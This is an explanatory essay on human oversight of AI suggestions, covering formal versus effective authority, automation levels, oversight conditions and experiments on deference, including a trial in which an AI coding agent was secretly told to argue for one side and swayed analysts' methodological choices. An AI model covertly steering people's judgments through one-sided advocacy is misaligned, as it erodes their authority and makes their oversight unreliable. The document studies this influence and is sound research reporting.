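# Human oversight of AI suggestions: reversibility, recalibration and who makes the final decision

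## What does it mean for a person to keep the final decision?

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm. Much of it concerns suggestions, which are outputs that propose, rank or favour an option that a person may accept, change or reject. Doctors receive suggested diagnoses, judges receive risk scores for defendants, and recruiters receive shortlists of applicants. The person usually makes the final decision. Engineers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades how much control this gives the person, first in relation to remotely operated machines and human subordinates, and more recently in relation to AI.

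Suppose, for example, that a urologist has a patient with early prostate cancer. The hospital's software reads the patient's record and lists surgery to remove the prostate first, external radiotherapy second and active surveillance (regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer advances) third. The list omits a fourth option, radioactive seeds placed inside the prostate, because it scored below a cut-off. Hospital policy makes the urologist responsible for the choice she recommends, and no treatment starts until she signs the order and the patient consents.

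American regulators generally regard a prioritised list of treatments as help for the doctor. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, deals with a law that excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. According to the CITI Program, a provider of compliance training, such software may inform or influence a clinician's judgment but may not replace or direct it, and a prioritised list typically meets this test. A list that meets it can still determine most of what the doctor does.

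### Formal and effective authority

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter. It is formal when a rule grants it, and effective when the person's own judgment determines the outcome. The urologist has formal authority because hospital policy names her. She also has effective authority if, before signing, she studies the scans, asks the patient what he fears most, and would have chosen surveillance if what she learned had supported it. If she would have signed for whichever option was ranked first, the ranking determines the outcome and her authority is only formal.

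The distinction has its classic treatment in the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from "real" authority, meaning effective control over decisions, and traced the gap between them to information. In their model a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first, some of them harmful. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which brings her a profit of B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which brings her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences fit hers. She accepts, since choosing blind might be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

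E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority although the principal signs. Suppose the urologist studies one case in five closely enough to form her own view, and the software always produces a ranking. The ranking then settles four cases in five.

On this account, rubber-stamping can be reasonable, because an uninformed principal who accepts the proposal is doing the best she can with what she knows. She also has less reason to become informed when the advice is good. A small increase in E brings her B(1 − eα) per unit, so she gains less from looking for herself as the agent becomes better informed and closer to her in aims. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency, both common in a busy clinic, also shift real authority downwards.

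An AI system has no career to advance, so it is less obvious what α stands for in the urologist's case. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) offers an answer by applying the economists' distinction to AI decision support. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor's training limits what the system will recommend. The hospital can adjust prompts and workflow, and the doctor can reword her question, but neither can undo the training, whereas a principal can ordinarily at least change a subordinate's incentives. If the vendor's choices happened to give removing the tumour more weight than preserving continence and sexual function, the system would rank surgery high for a reason that nobody in the hospital chose.

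Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. To override an AI suggestion is to reject or replace it. Their framework concerns scientific research and nobody has yet tested it in practice, but the criterion applies fairly easily to the clinic. So does their view that authority is specific to particular actions. The urologist may have the right to reject surgery for this patient but not to demand a new ranking or suspend the software after a series of bad rankings.

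Zheng and colleagues would also vary the strength of the approval with the stakes, with broad delegation for routine and reversible actions and stronger authorisation for costly or risky ones. Reversibility is how far a decision's effects can be undone, at what cost and until when. The urologist can end surveillance and operate later, provided the cancer has not advanced too far, but she cannot reverse the removal of a prostate.

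### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had a scale for dividing decisions between people and computers long before doctors had ranked lists. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. The wording most people know comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the computer

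1. offers no help;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, then informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it;
10. acts without regard to the person.

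The urologist's software is at level 3, and close to level 4 because it ranks one treatment first. Nothing happens without her, so by this measure she is firmly in charge.

A single scale of this kind captures little of the work that comes before the options appear. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. In the prostate case, the software gathers the test results and letters but misses a scanned note in which the family doctor explains that the patient is the only carer for his wife. It uses what it has gathered to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. It then scores the treatments, ranks three and drops the seeds as an option. The urologist signs and performs the operation herself. She fully controls the last stage, but the software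 has done nearly all of the first two and much of the third.

In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a blogger who builds AI tools in government, argues that earlier decisions determine the scope of the final one. In a public consultation, for example, software might label thousands of responses by theme. Officials still choose the policy, but picking out the important themes is already a judgment, and other labels might have made other policies look reasonable. benjosaur makes an exception for purely mechanical steps, such as forwarding a report, and notes that different officials would also have labelled the responses differently, so a different outcome in one case doesn't show whether people have lost control. If they have, the spread of outcomes over many cases should shift.

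Keeping the final decision cannot require a urologist to control all four stages. No urologist runs her own blood tests or reads every trial, and she relied on laboratories, colleagues and guidelines before she had software. It is more reasonable to require that she can go back a stage when something looks wrong. She should be able to open the letters, see which data went into the estimate, and display the treatments below the cut-off. She can then correct most errors from the earlier stages, instead of only choosing among three options that something else selected.

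### What the person needs

Ways to reverse a decision help only someone who is able and willing to use them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access (access to relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions.

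Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The urologist has it if she can order surveillance and the hospital then arranges it. She lacks it if the screen offers her only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a "disagree" button that has no effect. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a case that complicates that distinction somewhat. NarxCare, an American system, scores the addiction risk of patients who request opioids. Doctors may prescribe more than the system advises, but those who do risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licence and even being prosecuted. The option to deviate works when a doctor uses it, so it is not a pseudo-option. But the risks are so great that many doctors will not use it, which reduces their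 effective authority even though their causal power, strictly defined, stays intact.

Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The urologist's knowledge of prostate cancer gives her a good part of what she needs, but she may not know that a letter went unread or that the ranking included a fourth treatment. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it, makes the problem worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. The economic model predicts much the same.

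A person has self-control when she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a task too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. A urologist confirming her thirtieth list at the end of a long clinic may have full power to intervene and all the relevant facts on the screen, but be too tired or bored to use them.

Fitting intentions are the hardest to see from outside. The overseer must want to reduce risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. An indifferent overseer fails this condition, and so does one whose roles conflict, such as a recruiter who must fill posts with the best-scoring candidates and also catch unfair scores. The urologist is in a similar position, because she uses the list to get through her clinic and should also notice its mistakes. Fear of having to justify an override can have the same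 effect, and the NarxCare doctors' trouble would be an example. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are the same ones that make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the software hid the family doctor's letter and the urologist had no way to know of it, she is not morally responsible for missing it, even if her signature suggests otherwise. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, and they warn against equating the two. The account is weakest in its use of the word "sufficient", because effectiveness comes in degrees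 and they deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The definition alone therefore cannot show that a hospital is wrong when it says its doctors know enough.

### Oversight beyond the single case

So far the urologist has worked alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as something an organisation has to set up, partly because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. They define it as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

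Monitoring is meant to give a person the knowledge they need, and it can fail in three ways. The information may be missing, as with the unread letter. It may be on the screen but go unnoticed, like a warning in small grey type. Or the urologist may notice it but misread it, taking a 10% risk of spread within ten years for a 10% risk each year. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

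Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects single outputs before they do harm. The urologist replaces surgery with surveillance for one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. A clinical safety officer finds that the software ranks surgery too high for men over 75 and has the developers correct it.
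- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require the vendor to retrain the model.

The layers matter because an override changes one patient's treatment but not the system's later rankings. A doctor who corrects the same mistake every week has authority over her own cases, but she can't fix the cause unless her corrections reach somebody who can act on them. That person's response is often recalibration, which means correcting the system's stated confidence, people's trust in it or the system itself after evidence of error. But adding overseers does not guarantee that anyone will act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their own template to a hiring system, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

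They also grade effectiveness by how much people have to do. The least demanding grade is handover, in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the software returns no ranking for a rare tumour. For error detection, the urologist must spot a bad ranking that looks like any other and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, well enough that the urologist and software together do better than either alone.

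At that grade, the urologist's own interventions can cause harm, since an override can be a mistake. A doctor who rejects every ranking out of pride has a great deal of effective authority, but her patients may be worse off as a result. A doctor can therefore keep the final decision and still oversee the system badly. The two accounts of effectiveness differ in a similar way. Sterz and colleagues define it by what the overseer has, while Gaube and colleagues define it by the effect on harm. A hospital has reason to look at both, because it can check the overseer's conditions before it switches the software on but can check the harm only afterwards.

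### Keeping one's own judgment

People also care about keeping decisions for reasons other than safety, such as autonomy, the ability to decide and act on one's own values. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control, and, within a profession, the ability to make informed judgments. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values are her own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. A person can lose either in one area of life and keep it in others.

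Competence suffers when a tool gives no sign that it is failing. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiographer can see when a patient fails to hold his breath during a scan. But a ranking for a patient very different from those in the training data looks the same as any other. The urologist then has little way of knowing when to question the ranking, and must rely on general claims about its accuracy. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence even if her medical knowledge is unchanged, because she can no longer track when her decisions serve her own aims.

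Authenticity is harder to pin down, and the authors admit that philosophers agree on little here. People's values change, often for good reasons. As a minimum they propose that the person must be able in principle to become aware of the change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. Suppose that after some years of rankings which favour removing the tumour, the urologist has come to care less about incontinence than she used to, and has no way of noticing. She might still satisfy all four conditions for effective oversight on any given afternoon. She can intervene, she knows the facts, she is awake, and she wants to prevent harm. Her idea of what counts as harm has moved. (A ranking can also steer her without changing her values at all, which is the province of nudging.)

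Some losses of autonomy are not worth resisting. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who gets worse at coding unaided but produces better code with an assistant, and they see nothing wrong with this in itself. They worry far more about losing control over decisions and values. By that standard, the urologist can let the software calculate the risk of spread, but she should still be able to discuss with the patient herself how much a year of incontinence would matter to him, given that he has a wife to look after.

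## How far do AI suggestions settle what people decide?

A urologist's signature looks the same whether she weighed three treatments or took the first one on the list. Experimenters can tell these cases apart, at least across many people, by changing the suggestion at random and keeping everything else the same. If people's choices change too, the suggestion partly determines what they decide.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a trial of this kind in October 2026. Its own summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), begins from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

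### Four defensible choices and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for farmers. All had practical experience of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a measure. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The farming cooperative and its data were fictional.

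About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything:

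1. measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield per dollar of operating cost;
2. compare the change on farms that joined with the change on farms that did not (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare the farms' levels directly and adjust for other differences between them;
3. estimate the effect on the enrolled farms only, or on the whole membership;
4. count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

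A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, leave the data alone, and give way if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. Nobody told the analysts about the coin flips, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, adds that none of them guessed.

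On the four methodological choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report that the agent's lean had an effect of 72 percentage points. The two figures express the same result. Call the options A and B. Let p be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent leans towards A, and q the share who choose A when it leans towards B. The effect is p − q. An analyst agrees with the agent by choosing A in the first case and B in the second, so if the coin sends half of them each way,

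agreement = ½p + ½(1 − q) = (1 + p − q)/2 = (1 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86.

An agent with no influence would give p = q and an agreement of 50%.

The figure of 72 is a better measure than 86 of how much the agent settled. Suppose that, of 100 choices, 72 go whichever way the coin points and the other 28 do not depend on it. Half of those 28 will match the agent's side by chance, which brings the agreement to 86. 新智元's headline claim that AI controls 86% of the experts' key decisions also counts those 14 chance matches. The true share could be somewhat above 72% if a few analysts reacted against the agent, since each of them would cancel out a follower in the average.

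### How the agent's side prevailed

The agent swayed the analysts' decisions without making false claims by, in the authors' words, "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Timing probably added to the agent's influence. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. The pull of a first number or proposal is called anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. In the usual account, people adjust too little from a starting point. Many of these analysts probably had no view yet, so the agent's suggestion had little to displace.

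When analysts had already taken a side and the agent contradicted it, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies that about 7% switched even without being contradicted. The 60% figure is uncertain because it probably rests on a few dozen cases at most. Fifty analysts made about 200 methodological choices, and if the agent gave its view first in 77% of these, the analyst did so in only about 46. The agent would have contradicted perhaps half of those. Still, a gap of 53 points is large enough that a good deal of noise would not erase it.

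The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, a shift of 17 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial was unlikely to measure effects of this size precisely. The results are compatible with no direct influence or with a fairly strong one.

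The analysts may have kept the recommendation partly because it followed from the numbers, but the numbers depended on the four earlier choices. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, against a threshold of only 3 to 4%. An analysis not planned in advance supports this. Among analysts who recommended either expansion or closure, the four randomly assigned leans correctly predicted the recommendation 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. An agent could therefore leave the last question entirely to the analyst and still strongly influence the answer. This is what benjosaur feared could happen when software labels the responses to a public consultation.

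### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify them, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (This figure is unrelated to the 77% of decisions in which the agent spoke first.) Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

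The evidence does not prove that experts cannot tell their own thoughts from a machine's, although press accounts took it as proof. When asked to justify a choice, someone who has accepted a good argument will normally give the argument and leave out who supplied it. A doctor asked why she operated will mention the grade of the tumour, not the colleague who pointed it out. Nearly half the analysts also declined to call the recommendation more their own than the agent's, so many of them had some idea of how much help they had received.

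The justifications show how little an outsider can learn by asking. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that self-reports give an incomplete picture of AI's influence, and that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. A board that read these reports would have found sensible reasons for every choice, and equally sensible reasons for the opposite choices if the coin had landed the other way.

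Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. The answer matters more for how one regards the analysts than for who had effective authority. Even an analyst who listened carefully and was convinced would, in most cases, have been just as convinced of the other option had it been suggested, so although she used her judgment, it did not decide between the two.

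### What the trial can support

The sample of 50 people is small for most of these questions, but large enough to detect an effect of 72 points. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to fit the data. Both problems are a greater worry for the borderline results than for the main one.

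The participants knew the methods but not farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. They also had no real board to answer to. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict a lot of deference here, because finding things out for oneself takes effort and the participants had little to gain from doing so for a fictional cooperative. In a real job, the model would predict that higher stakes reduce an analyst's deference and more deadlines increase it.

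Commercial agents do not normally receive secret instructions to take sides, but they may still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. This shows a consistent preference, but not that an ordinary agent would argue for it as persistently as this one did. The trial also did not include a human adviser with the same instructions, so it cannot show that people defer to an AI more than to a persuasive colleague.

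Another comparison favours the agent. Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, 55% of the unaided analyses had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 55% is only six analyses, and participants chose their own group, so people who avoid AI may have differed in skill or in how they worked. Still, a capable coding agent very likely prevents some coding errors.

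### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible suggestion?

The concept of appropriate reliance applies when advice is either right or wrong. It doesn't clearly apply to a choice between two defensible options, which is why Herdağdelen and colleagues distinguish their question from older research on overreliance. An analyst who weighted farms equally because the agent favoured that option made no error. If the agent also reduced real errors, analysts who deferred to it arguably served the cooperative better.

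Someone who defends deferring to AI suggestions can also argue that an analyst without them would have chosen by habit or by her old professor's preferences. It is not obvious why a board should prefer a choice made this way to a coin toss.

One answer is that some of the choices were about values. Weighting by production lets the large farms dominate the estimate, while counting each farm once treats the members as equals. The cooperative may well have a view on this, but an analyst who takes the agent's option as a technical detail will not ask the board. The urologist faces the same kind of choice when surgery and radiotherapy are both medically defensible. She makes no medical mistake by going with the software's first choice, but the patient's priorities should have decided the treatment, and he may never learn that there was a choice.

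The other answer concerns many analysts together. Suppose a government commissions ten independent evaluations of a policy. If the analysts choose their methods in different ways and their results disagree, the government learns that the answer depends on the method. If all ten use the same agent and accept its usual choices of method, their results will tend to agree, which will look like strong evidence. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI itself. Individual analysts' arbitrary habits are useful here because they vary. Comparing results across many analysts is also how one would look for the shift in the spread of outcomes that benjosaur proposed as a sign of lost control.

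So deference on such questions can be harmless in each case and costly in the aggregate. Ordinary review will not catch it, since a reviewer who looks for errors finds none. (Whether one-sided but honest advocacy can amount to manipulation is a separate matter, and depends on what manipulation is.)

### When the suggestion is wrong

When a task has right answers, researchers can plant errors in the AI's suggestions and count how many of the errors people miss. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,784 participants in *Bias in the Loop*. Participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with values that an AI had extracted from the tables, and could accept each value or flag it as incorrect. They needed almost no expertise to check a value, because they only had to look at the right cell.

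In one version of the task, people who flagged an error also had to type in the correct number. People in this version made fewer corrections overall and accepted more wrong values, even though typing a number takes only a few seconds of extra work. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference, which suggests that people did not accept wrong values simply because they lacked a reward for care. The accuracy of the AI's early suggestions did not matter either.

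The best predictor of performance was people's existing attitude to AI. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall than those who favoured automation. Beck and colleagues only measured these attitudes, so sceptics may simply be more careful people, and the result does not show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

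Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, include the human comparison that the Anthropic trial lacked. They had teachers in Greece review a piece of student work that had been given a wrong score. For the same work and score, some teachers read that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. The researchers also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that 1,339 teachers took part. In the harsh version it describes, ticks beside four of the five parts make the work worth eight points, but the score given is five, so the page contains everything a teacher needs to correct it.

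The researchers measured the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the mark the work deserved. The gap for harsh scores was 22% larger when they were labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient scores.

The 22% is a relative figure. If teachers who believed a colleague had given the five left the mark one point too low on average, those who believed an AI had given it would leave it about 1.2 points too low. Teachers also did not fully correct the marks they attributed to colleagues, since a percentage increase needs a baseline above zero. The AI label added to the uncorrected error in this experiment, but most of that error would have remained without it.

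The effect may have been limited to harsh scores because teachers see severity as a human failing, such as a colleague's bad mood, and assume that software has no moods. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation. Teachers' general distrust of AI did not protect the students. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that what the teachers said about AI did not match what they did with its scores. This need not contradict Beck and colleagues, who compared sceptics with enthusiasts. Teachers may be wary of AI on the whole, and the wariest may still have corrected the most.

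### Pathologists and the seven per cent

Doctors reading images can rarely check a suggestion as easily as they could check a value in a table. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

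The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it sometimes led them to replace a correct estimate they had made alone with a wrong one from the AI. The researchers put this rate at about 7% and note that earlier work in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11%.

The 7% figure counts cases in which experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, but the definition leaves unclear what the 7% is a share of. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI help. If the 7% is a share of all of them, there were about 39 such cases. If it is a share of the estimates that were correct at first, there were fewer. It could also be a share of the cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong, the only ones where this kind of mistake can happen. Suppose there were 80 of those. Then 7% would mean that experts gave up about six correct judgments, which would be reassuring. But if the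 7% is a share of all estimates, 39 cases out of those 80 would mean that experts yielded to bad advice almost half the time, which would be alarming.

An estimate of a percentage is correct only within some margin, and a wider or narrower margin would change the count. An expert who estimates the same image twice will also sometimes do worse the second time without any help. The experiment had no group that repeated the task alone, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency.

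Rosbach and colleagues also looked at how far the experts moved towards the AI. A standard measure for this is the weight of advice,

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it entirely. Researchers using a related statistical model found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

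A weight near one half may be sensible, though the researchers describe it as anchoring, and hence as a bias. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average has half the error variance of either one. The researchers themselves cite 50% as the rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, but people usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's view. By that standard, most people listen too little, and the pathologists, who did better with the AI than without it, may have come close to using it well.

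Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth. This is consistent with experts relying more on the AI's suggestion when they have no time to look again.

### Why people defer in one task and overcorrect in another

People can follow AI suggestions too little as well as too much. For example, experienced tutors who assess other tutors' replies often override correct AI judgments, and so miss gains that less experienced people make by accepting them. Simple arithmetic shows why deferring and overcorrecting can both lead to worse decisions, and why the same attitude can help in one task and hurt in another.

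Suppose that every case has two possible answers and that the AI is right with probability a. A reviewer overrides wrong suggestions with probability h and right ones with probability f. Each override swaps the answer for the other one. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

A reviewer improves on the AI alone only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, where a is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of wrong suggestions she corrects and f is the share of right suggestions she rejects. This means h/f must be greater than a/(1 − a). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one. If she corrects 60% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the right suggestions, the pair is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. If she rejects only 2% of the right suggestions, accuracy rises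 to about 94%.

Sceptical reviewers tend to catch more wrong suggestions but also reject more right ones. In the emissions task, a suspicious reviewer could check the table, so she caught errors and rejected few correct values. Where the evidence is open to interpretation, as with a tutor's reply, suspicions are harder to check and reviewers reject more suggestions that were right. Reviewers have to be more selective as the AI improves, because at 99% accuracy there are 99 right suggestions for every wrong one.

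This scheme does not apply to the Anthropic trial, because h and f have no meaning when both options are defensible. Personal differences also mattered less in that trial, perhaps because even a sceptical analyst who checked the agent's suggestion would find it defensible. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the analysts. Among the pathologists, by contrast, professional experience and confidence in their unaided judgments were associated with less reliance on the AI, and in the emissions task attitudes mattered more than anything else measured. But 50 analysts is a small sample for detecting the effects of personal differences, and a larger trial might find some.

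Forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion seems to matter too. Every pathologist had already judged each image alone, and their own first estimates kept slightly more influence than the AI's. Most of the analysts heard the agent's side before they had formed a view. The two groups also differed in their tasks and in how influence was measured, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Even the analysts who committed to a view first switched more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

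People's confidence is an unreliable sign of how much they rely on AI. Pathologists who were more confident while working with the AI relied on it more, but analysts who always followed the agent were only as confident in their recommendations as the other analysts. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

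A hospital therefore cannot use the number of overrides to measure how much its software determines decisions. If urologists reject 5% of the rankings, they may be checking excellent software attentively or approving poor software's rankings without paying attention. To find out, the hospital would have to put known errors into simulated cases, as the experimenters did, and count both the errors that the doctors catch and the good rankings that they reject. For patients with two defensible treatments, it would need a test closer to the coin flip. It would show the same simulated patient to different urologists, vary which treatment is ranked first, and measure how much their final choices change with the ranking.

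## When is nudging manipulation, and when is it help with navigation?

Suppose the hospital runs this test and finds that 40% of urologists change their choice when the software ranks a different treatment first. The software clearly steers them, but that alone doesn't make it objectionable, since road signs and colleagues with good advice steer people too. Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person through the way it affects their judgment. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence do this, and so reach different verdicts on fairly ordinary software.

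### Nudges and the GPS

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture is the way someone orders, frames, presets or filters options before another person chooses. A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Ranking surgery first is therefore a nudge. The NarxCare score is more than a nudge, because doctors who prescribe against it risk their licences. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) counts reminders, warnings and default rules (which settle what happens if a person does nothing) as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines.

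One of Sunstein's main examples is the GPS in a car. It tells the driver how to reach a destination she has chosen, and she can ignore it without penalty. Sunstein calls this kind of help navigability, meaning how easily people can get where they want to go. He argues that a GPS promotes human agency, and that ethical objections to a nudge become much weaker when its designers aim at navigability, provided we can trust them when they say so. The example also answers the charge that nudges exist to exploit people's biases, because even a driver with no biases benefits from directions in an unfamiliar town.

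The prostate software ranks options by the vendor's priorities, and nobody asked the patient about his. With a GPS, the driver chooses the destination. The urologist can ignore the ranking and order surveillance, just as a driver can ignore a GPS, but few people would call the software a navigation aid for that reason alone.

Sunstein agrees with the philosopher Chris Mills that a nudge puts autonomy at risk if its designers do not respect people's own ends, or if opting out is seriously difficult. The dispute is therefore about which nudges are acceptable and how to recognise them.

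### Four accounts of manipulation

People usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Four of the proposed definitions are most relevant to AI suggestions.

On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without deliberating, though real ones almost certainly do not work this well. This strict meaning of "bypass" excludes nearly everything, even guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative although they work through the victim's own thinking. But if the word covers every non-rational influence, it includes too much, such as gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and a smart suit at a job interview.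 Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation makes deliberation worse without bypassing it. Moti Gorin, for example, describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in nudges such as nutrition labels, which help people make informed decisions. But they find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level,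 because the placement works outside the customers' awareness and makes use of a bias.

The usual counterexample is manipulation in plain sight. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide his strategy and failing. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but Mike's strategy can work even when he is open about it.

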